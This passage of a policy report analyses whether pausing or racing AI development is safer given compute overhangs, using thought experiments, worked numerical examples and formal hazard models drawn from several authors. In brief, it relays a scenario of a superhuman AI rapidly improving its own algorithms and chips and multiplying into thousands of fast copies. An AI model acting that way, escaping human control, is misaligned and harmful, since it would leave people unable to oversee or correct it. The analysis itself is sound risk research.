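So far "racing" has mostly meant training more capable systems on existing chips. It can also mean building more chips, which increases the overhang instead of reducing it.

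The difference became important in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely doubted that Altman would get close to that much, but noted that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely argued that cheaper computing speeds up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it better. In a later comment, Lovely added that OpenAI had made computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

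| Policy | Effect on unused compute |
|---|---|
| Train larger models on existing chips, or apply known methods to them | Shrinks it |
| Build more chips | Enlarges it |
| Pause large training runs while chip production continues | Enlarges it |
| Restrict chip production while training continues | Shrinks it, or slows its growth |

Someone who worries only about unused compute should therefore want larger training runs and fewer new chips. But in what people usually call an AI race, companies expand both training runs and chip supply as much as they can. Research on new methods could widen or narrow the gap between what existing chips could support and what labs have built. A discovery immediately raises what the chips could support, and the gap closes only when labs apply it.

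This is a problem for the parity objection. Premise 3, that racing narrows the gap, is true of larger training runs. Premise 5, that racing doesn't do good on balance, gets much of its appeal from the picture of an ordinary race, with huge investments in chips. If "racing" means different things in the two premises, the argument fails. The halt advocate can repair it by restricting "racing" to larger training runs on existing chips, but must then show that this narrower policy is bad too.

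Some people think that even building chips doesn't have to create an overhang. In the comments on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, someone who worked on AI chips compared idle chips to explosives and chips in constant use to fuel in a rocket engine. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see the results of each increase in scale, and progress should be fairly continuous. The commenter added that chips designed for today's models may not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

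This is a good point about the training overhang, but the chips are still there when a training run ends, and they can run copies of the model or train the next one. Another commenter replied that anyone who fears a sudden breakthrough in algorithms should want fewer flexible chips, and that Altman's plan would surely produce more of them. That seems right unless the new chips are very specialised.

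A third participant in the discussion tried to extend overhang reasoning to chip factories. If unused chips are dangerous, the participant argued, so is the unused ability to build factories or develop nanotechnology, because a powerful AI could exploit it. By that reasoning, we would be safer if every technology advanced faster.

Two thought experiments show why this doesn't follow. If the next century's technical progress all happened overnight, we would probably have extremely powerful AI tomorrow, which would be a very fast takeoff. And if everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then resumed work, takeoff would be no faster than if they had stayed awake. An overhang forms when some inputs to AI advance while others stand still, so anyone who uses the argument has to name the input that is holding AI back. If that input is chips, they should strongly oppose building chips faster.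 The participant later admitted that they had perhaps got "carried away with the whole 'everything overhang' idea".

### The mirror image of a pause

The function V treats speed as constant, but speed changes over the course of a pause. Capability falls behind its old path and then, according to the overhang argument, catches up. The opposite of a pause is therefore a sprint followed by a slowdown, in which capability moves ahead of its old path and later rejoins it.

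The parity objection is stronger here. Pausing and then catching up is supposedly bad because the fastest progress comes at the end, when systems are most dangerous and researchers most need time. If so, a sprint followed by a slowdown should be good, because progress is slower at the end. In 2023, Altman preferred a similar path, with an early AGI and a slow takeoff.

But a slowdown after a sprint needs a cause. Catch-up after a pause has an obvious one, since companies have unused chips and can make money by using them. The most natural explanation for a slowdown is that labs have closed the gap and have no easy gains left, so A can grow only as fast as P. If A was already growing at that rate before the sprint, progress returns to its old speed from a higher level, so dangerous systems arrive earlier and researchers get no extra time with them.

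Speeding up leads to a real slowdown later if labs had been growing faster than chips and methods could support indefinitely, for example by spending a larger share of their money on training every year. They then reach the limit sooner and have to slow down sooner. Christiano's argument that faster progress early on is partly offset by slower progress later seems to depend on something like this. But the slowdown only helps safety if it comes when AI is powerful enough to teach researchers something important and not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

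The other possible cause is a decision to slow down. OpenAI expected developers to coordinate at critical moments, but the developers would have to recognise those moments in time. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* uses a scale from 0 to 10 and points out that people who want to study each level in turn assume they know danger begins at 10, and not at 9, 7 or 2. If danger begins at 7, a lab that plans to sprint to 8 and then slow down will slow down too late.

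It is also unclear why developers would have to sprint before they could agree to go slowly. OpenAI argued that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", which Lovely found far from obvious. Commercial pressure makes developers likely to catch up after a pause, but also unlikely to slow down voluntarily after a sprint. Someone can therefore expect a pause to end in a jump without expecting a sprint to end in a slowdown. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, although it is weaker if governments can enforce the slowdown.

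### Which claims the objection affects

Many people who bring up overhangs aren't claiming that a pause would do net harm. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates four claims:

1. A pause would do net harm, because it would cause an overhang.
2. A pause would help less than a simple estimate suggests, because it would cause an overhang.
3. People shouldn't spend effort on arranging or enforcing a pause, because doing so would damage their public image.
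4. People shouldn't spend effort on arranging or enforcing a pause, because some other goal would be a better use of it.

The parity objection is aimed at the claim of net harm. The corresponding claim about racing is that it would do net good.

If a pause merely helps less than it seems, the corresponding claim about racing is that it does less harm than it seems. Someone like Christiano can accept both claims and still oppose racing.

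Reversing the claims about effort doesn't produce a useful argument for speeding up AI. Even if campaigning for a pause would make safety researchers look foolish, campaigning for a race wouldn't necessarily improve their reputation. Either campaign would also take effort away from other work, such as improving security at AI companies. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* rightly says that claims about better uses of effort are hard to judge without a good model of the alternatives, but the parity objection doesn't help us judge them.

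Even the claim that a pause would do net harm combines two ideas. One is that most progress on alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman. The other is that capabilities would rebound so fast after a pause that researchers would have made less progress on alignment by the time AI reached any given level.

Even if researchers learn most from studying more advanced models, that isn't enough to justify speeding up. Suppose they learn nothing useful until nearly superhuman models exist. Reaching those models sooner wouldn't sacrifice any useful research, but it would help only if researchers then had longer to study them before things became dangerous, which again requires a slowdown near the end. The claim that AI progress rebounds after a pause doesn't imply, without some further reason, that progress would slow down after a period of speeding up.

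The objection is strongest against someone who says only that pauses are harmful because wider gaps are harmful, and weaker against someone who explains how the rebound would happen and why a sprint would not have the opposite effect.

### Who has to prove what

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that overhangs make a pause harmful. The first-order effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI. The rebound is a second-order effect, because it happens only as a result of the delay. A pause is harmful overall only if the rebound outweighs the delay. The post accepts that second-order effects are sometimes larger than first-order ones, but argues that we should expect them not to be until someone has examined the details.

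This is convincing if we measure the years until dangerous AI arrives. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in four years without a pause, and a ten-year pause holds. Superintelligence then arrives at least six years later, however fast progress is after the pause. If it is more than ten years away without a pause, the same pause gains less time, and the delay could disappear if progress caught up completely afterward.

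But Belrose and others who make the overhang argument can accept that a pause would delay dangerous AI and still say that the time researchers lose near the end is worth more than the time they gain at the beginning. It is then much less clear which effect is first-order. If we count years, the main effect is the delay, which the rebound partly undoes, but if we count months of work with advanced systems, it is the loss of those months. We can't use a rule about first-order and second-order effects to decide which kind of time is worth more.

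The presumption is still useful against people who assume that mentioning an overhang refutes the case for a pause. It counts for little against someone who has seriously estimated how fast the rebound would be and how much researchers learn from stronger systems. The only good reply then is to dispute the estimate.

The first-order effect of racing is to bring dangerous AI closer, and any smoother progress later is a second-order benefit. This is a reason to be suspicious of racing even before knowing the size of the overhang. But anyone who dismisses the case for racing on this ground has to let halt advocates use the same reasoning against the overhang argument, since the first-order effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI and the rebound is a second-order harm. An opponent of a pause who keeps the overhang argument but rejects racing needs evidence that the rebound would be bad enough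 to outweigh the delay, and a reason why racing wouldn't bring a matching benefit.

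## Premises that could justify opposing both a pause and a race

Simple arithmetic shows what someone must believe to oppose both a pause and a race. Suppose frontier progress stops for T months and later catch-up recovers a share c of the lost progress, where c is 1 for a complete rebound and 0 for none. Researchers gain T months with today's systems but lose cT months later, when systems are more advanced. If a month with advanced systems is worth k months with today's, the pause does good when kc is below 1 and harm when kc is above 1.

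If a race puts AI T months ahead, researchers lose T months with today's systems. If progress then slows down, they get back a share d of that time with more advanced systems, so the race helps only if kd is above 1. Someone who opposes both policies therefore has to think that kc is above 1 and kd is below 1. For example, suppose a month with the more advanced systems is worth two with today's (k = 2), a pause later loses 80% of the time it gains (c = 0.8), and a race later regains 20% of the time it loses (d = 0.2). A ten-month pause then gains ten months with today's systems and loses eight with more advanced ones, which are worth sixteen of today's. A ten-month race loses ten months with today's systems and regains two with more advanced ones, worth four of today's. Either policy results in a net loss equivalent to six months of research with today's systems.

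The parity objection in effect assumes that c and d are equal. Then kc and kd are also equal, and unless both are exactly 1, either a pause or a race must do good. Someone who opposes both can respond by explaining why catch-up after a pause would be stronger than the slowdown after a race, or by pointing to harms that this calculation leaves out.

### Catch-up after a pause

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In the first, labs return to an underlying curve of progress once they are free to, so c is 1. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate and a year's pause leaves capabilities permanently a year behind, so c is 0. The overhang argument needs something close to the first model.

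One of Stein-Perlman's questions helps to tell them apart. If a lab had trained a model in 2018 with as much computing power as OpenAI later used for GPT-4, how much weaker than GPT-4 would it have been? If it would have been only a little weaker, computing power was the main thing missing, and a lab that comes out of a pause with more chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, researchers had to learn something in the meantime, and catching up depends on whether they could have learned it during a pause.

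They probably couldn't have learned all of it, because labs learn from each large training run how to do a bigger one. AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate data for training later models. Frightening capabilities could instead slow progress by turning the public or governments against further development. But Stein-Perlman thinks the overall effect is to speed up progress, which makes full catch-up less realistic.

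The case against pausing depends on catch-up, but catch-up doesn't automatically rule out racing. If the underlying curve is a ceiling and labs are already at it, they cannot move ahead of it, which is the kink described in the previous section. If the curve is only a trend, a lab that races ahead of it may fall back to it later, in which case d is also high and catch-up supports racing as strongly as it counts against pausing.

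The feedback gives a better reason to reject racing. A sprint brings in revenue and investment sooner, so it may speed up later progress instead of slowing it, which would make d small or even negative. The same feedback also makes c smaller, because a paused lab goes without the revenue and the experience. The feedback therefore distinguishes a pause from a race, but it supports pausing, which doesn't help someone who opposes both.

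Stein-Perlman's two models also differ on what happens to a leading lab that pauses alone. In the first, the lab regains its lead when it resumes, and in the second, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. So an opponent of a pause who predicts both a complete rebound and a permanent loss of the lead has to explain why the rebound wouldn't restore the lead. Perhaps rivals could do something decisive while ahead.

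*Cruxes for overhang* doubts that history offers a good analogue for compute overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for one, and accepts that if catch-up after a pause were certain, it might be better not to pause now.

### Research that needs stronger systems, and research that needs time

Another premise is that safety researchers need access to more capable systems, as Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire*. The comments on *A note about differential technological development* include one small example in which the more capable system was easier to understand. People can't make much sense of the patterns that a simple image-recognition network detects after learning to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand those detected by a much deeper network trained on a large collection of photographs.

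This premise raises k, the value of later months compared with present ones. But k multiplies both c and d, so by itself the premise makes racing look better and pausing look worse. If research on today's systems were worthless, k would be infinite, and even a slight slowdown near the end would justify a race.

An opponent of racing therefore has to add that time before the advanced systems arrive is valuable too. Nate Soares argues for this in *A note about differential technological development* by distinguishing research that many people can do in parallel from serial research, whose steps must follow one another. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time.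 If someone brings it two years closer, the serial work can't be finished in time, even if they complete all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange.

The numbers are only illustrative, but Soares thinks calendar time is a key resource for alignment. Observing how current systems behave is easy to divide up, but work that needs new concepts isn't, and at worst it has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. Soares sees this pattern in the history of quantum physics and parts of mathematics.

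A commenter objected that nearly all these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering work can be divided among enough people that technology advances faster in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work on it in parallel once somebody does. I find this reasonable, but it depends on a pessimistic view of the field. Another commenter thought that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level, and that such AI could then help with the next stage.

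AIs might also get through serial steps faster than people can. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and puts much of his hope in automating their work, though he adds that the AIs would need time as well. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is speaking only for himself.) If AIs can do in a month the thinking that takes people five years, Soares's 25-year pieces shrink to five months, even though the steps still have to follow one another.

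Work that depends on biology is harder to speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a halt to make some people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, because somebody has to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. The plan therefore needs a lot of time but hardly any access to stronger AI.

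The serial premise justifies opposing a race, but alone it also supports a pause, so someone who opposes both also needs the premise about access. Suppose again that AI is now at 0 on the capability scale and dangerous systems are at 10. Suppose also that researchers can do the theory at any time but need systems at level 6 or above for their experiments, and that for political reasons nobody can hold AI back for more than 20 years. If AI advances at a steady speed, researchers get the following amounts of time.

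| Levels gained per year | Years before danger or the 20-year limit | Years with systems at level 6 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |

Now suppose the theory takes 12 years and the experiments take 5. A complete stop fails because researchers never get the systems they need. Racing at two levels a year fails because it leaves too little time for either the theory or the experiments. Any steady speed between 0.4 and 0.8 levels a year succeeds, so someone who believes this can consistently oppose both a stop and a race.

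But today's speed may be outside this range. If AI now gains one level a year, researchers in the example need it to slow down by at least a fifth. If the theory took only eight years and the experiments three, one level a year would be fine. Anyone defending the present speed has to estimate how long the two kinds of work take, because the premises don't include those durations.

The 20-year limit also matters, because without it any slower speed above zero would give researchers more time of both kinds, and the best policy would be to advance as slowly as possible. A moderate speed can be better than a very low one only if long delays are harmful or impossible.

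### Advancing now and pausing near human level

In the example, a changing speed would work better than a steady one. AI could advance two levels a year for three years, then stop at level 6. Researchers would still have 20 years for theory, and for the last 17 they would also have the systems they need for experiments. If this is feasible, the two premises together support racing now and pausing later.

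Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan for people alive today is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Others would wait to pause until AI reaches human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and because human-level AI could help with safety research.

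Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, answers that the later pause may never happen. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would be worth enormous sums, so companies and their lobbyists would fight hard to keep going. If it could speed up safety research, it could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, since capability gains are easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, governments would find it much harder to catch people who broke the rules.

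Dickens also doubts that a leading company would stop at the right moment. Continuing might kill everyone, but stopping would certainly lose the company most of its potential profit, and somebody else might build the dangerous system anyway. He can't imagine a company judging the risk rationally under that pressure. Finally, he worries that AI able to replace human labour could change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

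Most of these reasons concern willpower and enforcement, which the table leaves out. They are plausible, but Dickens makes the important counterargument that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it far more if it starts to take people's jobs. This could create enough political support for a pause to outweigh the money. Carlsmith also thinks that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that AI might help people monitor agreements. Dickens hopes public opposition will make pausing much easier, but doesn't think this is a reason to wait. He also admits that by the time governments are ready to act, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing "at human level".

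The plan to pause at human level also creates an overhang, because chips and methods pile up as they do during any other pause. When it ends, progress rebounds from level 6 instead of level 0, so AI moves fastest through the levels just below the dangerous ones. Someone who objects to a pause now because of the rebound should object more strongly to this one, unless they have a way to end it slowly. But that method would also work for a pause that began today.

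Carlsmith supports preparing to stop without racing first. He calls this "building the brakes", and the point is to be able to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This doesn't settle when to use the brakes, but unlike Bostrom's plan, it doesn't depend on reaching a particular level quickly.

### Thresholds

Racing can only help if it makes the final stretch of AI progress more gradual, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that intelligence probably has threshold effects, where a gradual increase in ability can suddenly have much larger consequences. Other animals could not adapt fast enough to the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was gradual in human terms but quick in evolutionary ones, or to the Industrial Revolution, which was quicker still.

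Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power to run, which supporters of racing would consider the safe case because nobody could run many copies. The AI might still be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, and before long there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

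Their other argument is again the inference overhang, which arises because a lab can use its training chips to run many copies of the model once training ends. A race doesn't remove this overhang, because training a larger model takes more chips, and the lab then has more chips available afterwards.

The argument about freed chips seems stronger than the one about more efficient methods, because it only requires that training an AI take much more compute than running it. The second argument depends on how fast the AI could discover those methods. It would have to test new algorithms on the same chips it was using to think, and factories would have to produce any new chips it designed. Efficiency might therefore improve over months or years, giving people some time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the AI might be able to find more efficient methods, but that possibility is enough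 to make racing an unreliable way to avoid a jump.

If they are right, d is close to zero and there is little reason to race. But the premise also weakens the case against pausing. If a jump is coming anyway, a pause causes a smaller loss of gradual progress and at least gives people more time before the jump.

An opponent of a pause can answer that the jump would be bigger after a pause because there would be more chips. At Belrose's rate of chip improvement, a breakthrough that would have led to 1,000 AIs might lead to about 2,300 after a three-year pause. How much worse this is depends on whether people could have controlled 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't have, so for them the extra chips make little difference.

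### Irreversibility

A government can lift a pause it regrets, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build an AI system. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but its researchers still know how they made it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people will have copies. Someone who doesn't know whether faster progress would help might therefore prefer to risk going too slowly, because they could correct that mistake later.

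This premise is a strong reason not to race, even for someone who doesn't know k, c or d. But it is also a reason to pause. A pause of a few months would do relatively little harm if it turned out to be a mistake, and it might give some evidence about how strong catch-up is. Someone who uses this premise and still opposes a pause has to argue that pauses also do irreversible harm.

Compute overhangs are one possible reason to oppose both a pause and a race. Labs would have more chips after a pause than before it, and lifting the pause wouldn't reverse that. If slow progress was safe only because chips were scarce, a long pause may permanently remove that safety. Governments could still restrict labs afterwards, so how much this matters depends on whether they can enforce a slow restart.

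A pause could also become permanent, as could the power needed to enforce it. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that political leaders could use the controls to keep themselves in power forever, especially while democracy is in decline. The result might be worse than human extinction because it could include vast suffering. According to the essay, the risks from such controls are likely to be significantly greater than the risks they are meant to prevent.

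I think the risk of permanent tyranny is a serious objection to some kinds of halt, though it applies much less to a short pause by a few large companies than to worldwide surveillance of AI research. Someone whose main fear is tyranny can oppose a pause for that reason, and oppose a race for fear of losing control of AI, without relying on the overhang argument.

The two concerns can lead to opposite rules. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses as one protection against abuse. These end an institution's powers on a fixed date unless somebody renews them. But Stein-Perlman lists a policy's expiry date among the ways a limit on training runs could suddenly disappear. A rule that expires automatically is harder for a would-be dictator to exploit, but it also gives labs a date on which they can all start using the overhang.

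### Side effects that have nothing to do with overhangs

The simplest way to oppose both policies is to have a separate reason for each. A person can think a pause is harmful because of the rebound, and a race is harmful because it would frighten a rival country into doing something terrible. The second reason is compatible with the first because it doesn't depend on c, d or k.

Some people claim that powerful AI would let the United States shift the international balance of power dramatically in its favour. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say that this may not be technically possible, but that even so, adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat.

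This doesn't show that every acceleration is dangerous. Patell and Guest recommend that the United States show restraint by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A country might be able to reassure its rivals of this while developing AI quickly. The danger is a reason not to race only to the extent that such reassurances fail or speed itself frightens rivals.

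Racing can also provoke others to race. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you have a reason to rush too, because extinction is less likely if you win and you would prefer to be in charge if things go well. But if the other country will hold back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 50, and winning may not be worth that.

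Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, and a country that starts to race may lead its rival to race too. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real incentives are this favourable. One side might not believe in the danger, or might care more about winning.

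In this example, mutual restraint is by far the best outcome, so the premise supports a joint slowdown at least as clearly as it counts against a race. The premise is less useful to someone who opposes all pauses than to someone who opposes only a pause by one country. If racing would make progress smoother, someone who shares Belrose's view of abrupt jumps could reject racing only if it had a very large side effect, such as a serious risk of war.

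Pausing can have side effects. Carlsmith is most concerned that international restraint could concentrate power, and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries. He mentions overhangs more briefly, as something that could harm "a civilization that hasn't adapted to built-up AI progress". This differs from Belrose's worry about alignment research, because even if researchers used a pause to make the next systems perfectly safe, schools, courts and employers might still have to cope with several years of new technology at once.

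Carlsmith nonetheless supports serious efforts at restraint. He treats overhangs as one drawback to weigh against the benefits of delay, and gives rough figures for another, the deaths and catastrophes that safe superintelligence could have prevented in the meantime. He assumes that 0.75 per cent of people die each year and that civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects that a well-run slowdown could easily do this for at least a few years.

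To add an overhang to this calculation, suppose that a year's pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by two percentage points if there were no rebound, and count only the survival of civilisation. The delay itself lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 of a point, so the pause does net harm only if the rebound adds more than 1.9 points of risk. Someone can take overhangs seriously and still support a pause, and they can oppose racing for any of the reasons above. Opposing both requires a much more definite view about the size of the rebound.

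### When overhang reasoning doesn't apply

The overhang argument works only if the gap between the AI that could be built and the AI that exists widens during a pause, someone eventually closes that gap, and they close it quickly. A pause that prevents any of these may still be a bad idea, but not because AI capabilities would jump when it ends.

If nobody ever lifts or evades a halt, labs can't use the overhang. Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The overhang argument doesn't apply while such a treaty holds, but it could apply when the treaty ends. Stein-Perlman thinks a limit on training runs could plausibly disappear suddenly, though this is far from inevitable. For example, a court might strike it down, or a government might abandon it after news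 of a foreign breakthrough.

Under a permanent cap on training runs, unlike a permanent halt, researchers could keep finding better algorithms and building more capable systems. If the cap held, nobody would ever release the stored-up computing power all at once, so there would be no jump from larger training runs. But dangerous AI could still arrive gradually, so the cap might not provide much safety.

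A halt that also stops chip production and algorithmic research prevents the gap from widening. Holden Karnofsky favours something close to this in *We're not ready*. He writes that if everyone shared his views on AI risk, there would be a global pause on general improvements in AI capabilities and on building more of the hardware. He is less sure that a partial pause would be good. Someone who worries about overhangs can consistently hold this position, because some of the inputs keep growing during a partial pause. Even a complete freeze would only stop the existing inference overhang from growing, not remove it.

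Stopping chip production alone isn't enough. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, today's chips could do the work of about 23 times as many after three years. Algorithmic research is also much harder to detect than a data centre.

Carlsmith uses the same estimate to work out how quickly a rogue developer working in secret might catch up with a paused leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do so in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months per halving, so the developer with a tenth could need anywhere from about one and a half to four years. Progress would probably be slower in a real pause, with fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, but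 AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he has serious doubts about whether they could do so for decades.

Some restrictions reduce what labs are able to build instead of leaving that ability unused. AI Impacts gives two examples: making computing power more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas between developers. A lab that can't afford the chips or doesn't know the method has no unused ability to draw on later. The overhang argument is therefore no objection to slowing AI in these ways, and it may even favour making chips more expensive.

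A gradual restart lets labs use the chips and methods that accumulated during a pause, but only slowly. Suppose chips and methods would support one more level of capability each year, and a three-year pause leaves labs three levels behind. If the rules then let AI advance by one level a year, capability doesn't jump, but the gap never closes, so the rules have to stay in place indefinitely. If they allow one and a half levels a year, the gap closes in six years. The pause still leaves researchers less time with each of the nine levels reached in those years, eight months instead of twelve, but nobody has to deal with three levels at once.

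Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine restraint as a single pause that ends when "the dam breaks". He would prefer restrictions at every stage, with developers allowed to move to the next one when they can show that it is safe enough. A small overhang might build up before each approval, but small stages would keep the jumps small. He also allows for loosening the standards if projects outside the system are catching up. That may sometimes be sensible, but if those projects catch up quickly, the approved developers may have to rush through several stages, which would turn the gradual restart into a jump.

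## What formal models say about pausing, racing and steady progress

A jump in capability is worse than gradual progress only if the same gains do more harm when they arrive faster. If they don't, gaining six levels in one year is no more dangerous than gaining one level a year for six years, and a rebound after a pause is much less worrying. Informal arguments often leave out the assumption that faster gains do more harm. Anyone who builds a formal model has to decide whether to include it, and that choice can change the conclusion about pausing.

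### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. In it, AI has ten points of capability left to gain before it reaches its most powerful form. The danger in any year equals the square of the points gained that year, so gaining one point in a year adds 1 unit of danger and gaining six adds 36.

In case A, labs already build the most capable systems their chips allow, and new chips allow one more point each year.

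| Policy in case A | Points gained | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 1 a year for ten years | 10 |
| Five-year pause with full catch-up | 0 for five years, 6 in year six, then 1 a year for four years | 40 |
| Five-year pause, then the old rate | 0 for five years, then 1 a year for ten years | 10 |
| Race with extra chips | 2 a year for five years | 20 |

The pause with full catch-up is four times as dangerous as steady progress, and nearly all of the danger comes in year six. If labs resume at the old rate, the pause only postpones the danger. Labs can't race on their existing chips, because they already use them to the limit, so a race needs more chips. If labs get enough of them to gain two points a year, each year adds 4 units and the total doubles. Someone who expects full catch-up can therefore oppose both a pause and a race, and the parity objection fails. (This is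 the kink described earlier, with a cost added for speed.)

In case B, chips already allow four points more than labs have built. Labs will close that gap in year seven whatever happens before then, perhaps because investors won't pay for much larger training runs until that year.

| Policy in case B | Points gained | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 0.5 a year for six years, then 7 in year seven | 50.5 |
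| Present pace | 1 a year for six years, then 4 in year seven | 22 |
| Early speed-up | 10/7 (about 1.4) a year for seven years | 14.3 |

The parity objection succeeds here, because going slower makes the jump in year seven bigger and going faster makes it smaller or removes it. Even a crude race would help. If labs doubled their pace for four years, they would use up the gap and could then gain only one point a year, for a total of 18.

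In Case B, speeding up helps only if labs eventually close the gap. If they never did, the total harm would be 10 at the present pace and 14.3 with the early speed-up, so speeding up would again make things worse. A halt advocate who uses the parity objection therefore has to show both that a large gap exists today, which is a matter of measurement, and that somebody will close it abruptly.

Both cases leave out danger that builds up with time, such as the misuse of systems that already exist. Suppose each year before the end adds one unit of danger in case A. Steady progress then totals 20 units, while the race and the pause without catch-up total 25 each. If each year adds four units instead, the race is safer than steady progress, with 40 units against 50. If each year adds only a quarter of a unit, half the present pace is safest, provided nobody uses the spare chips. The safest speed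 in this example, measured in multiples of today's speed, is the square root of the number of units each year adds. It equals today's speed only if each year happens to add exactly one unit.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system, and it builds up with each gain in capability. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, since the total risk grows for as long as humanity stays vulnerable to them. The creation of the first superintelligence would be a step risk, with a single spike of danger.

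Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both into a model of one frontier lab. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period. The lab's computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the lab does, and the lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

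hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

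If we learn nothing from safety research, total step hazard is the same at any speed, because a lab that moves twice as fast has twice the hazard rate for half as long. The total would then be 10 for every policy in case A of the worked example, including the pause with full catch-up. But total state hazard depends on how long the lab spends at each level, so moving faster reduces it.

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the whole period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that research speed grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, and that state and step hazard contribute equally. The danger rises steeply with capability. At full speed, the lab crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when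 three quarters of the cumulative hazard occurs.

Gan calls these numbers "judgments, not estimates", and other people's judgments are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

### Two ways to restart after a pause

Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, while its computing power quadruples. What happens next depends on how much of that computing power goes into capability research.

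One option is to repeat the path the lab would have followed without the pause. At full speed the lab spends half its computing power on capability research. After the pause, one eighth is enough to provide the same amount of computing at each stage. Gan calls this the replay identity:

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

K is the lab's computing power, G its growth rate, x₀ the share that normally goes to capability research, τ the length of the pause, and u the time since research started or restarted. Each milestone arrives exactly τ months late, so the lab does not catch up. The lab also has a lot of spare computing power, which it can use for safety research or its customers.

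The other option is to go back to spending half. The lab then has four times as much computing power for capability research as it would have had at that stage, so it initially moves twice as fast. The rest of the period takes about 11 months instead of 18, and the final milestone arrives 5.2 months late instead of 12. The catch-up share c from the previous section is therefore a little over one half.

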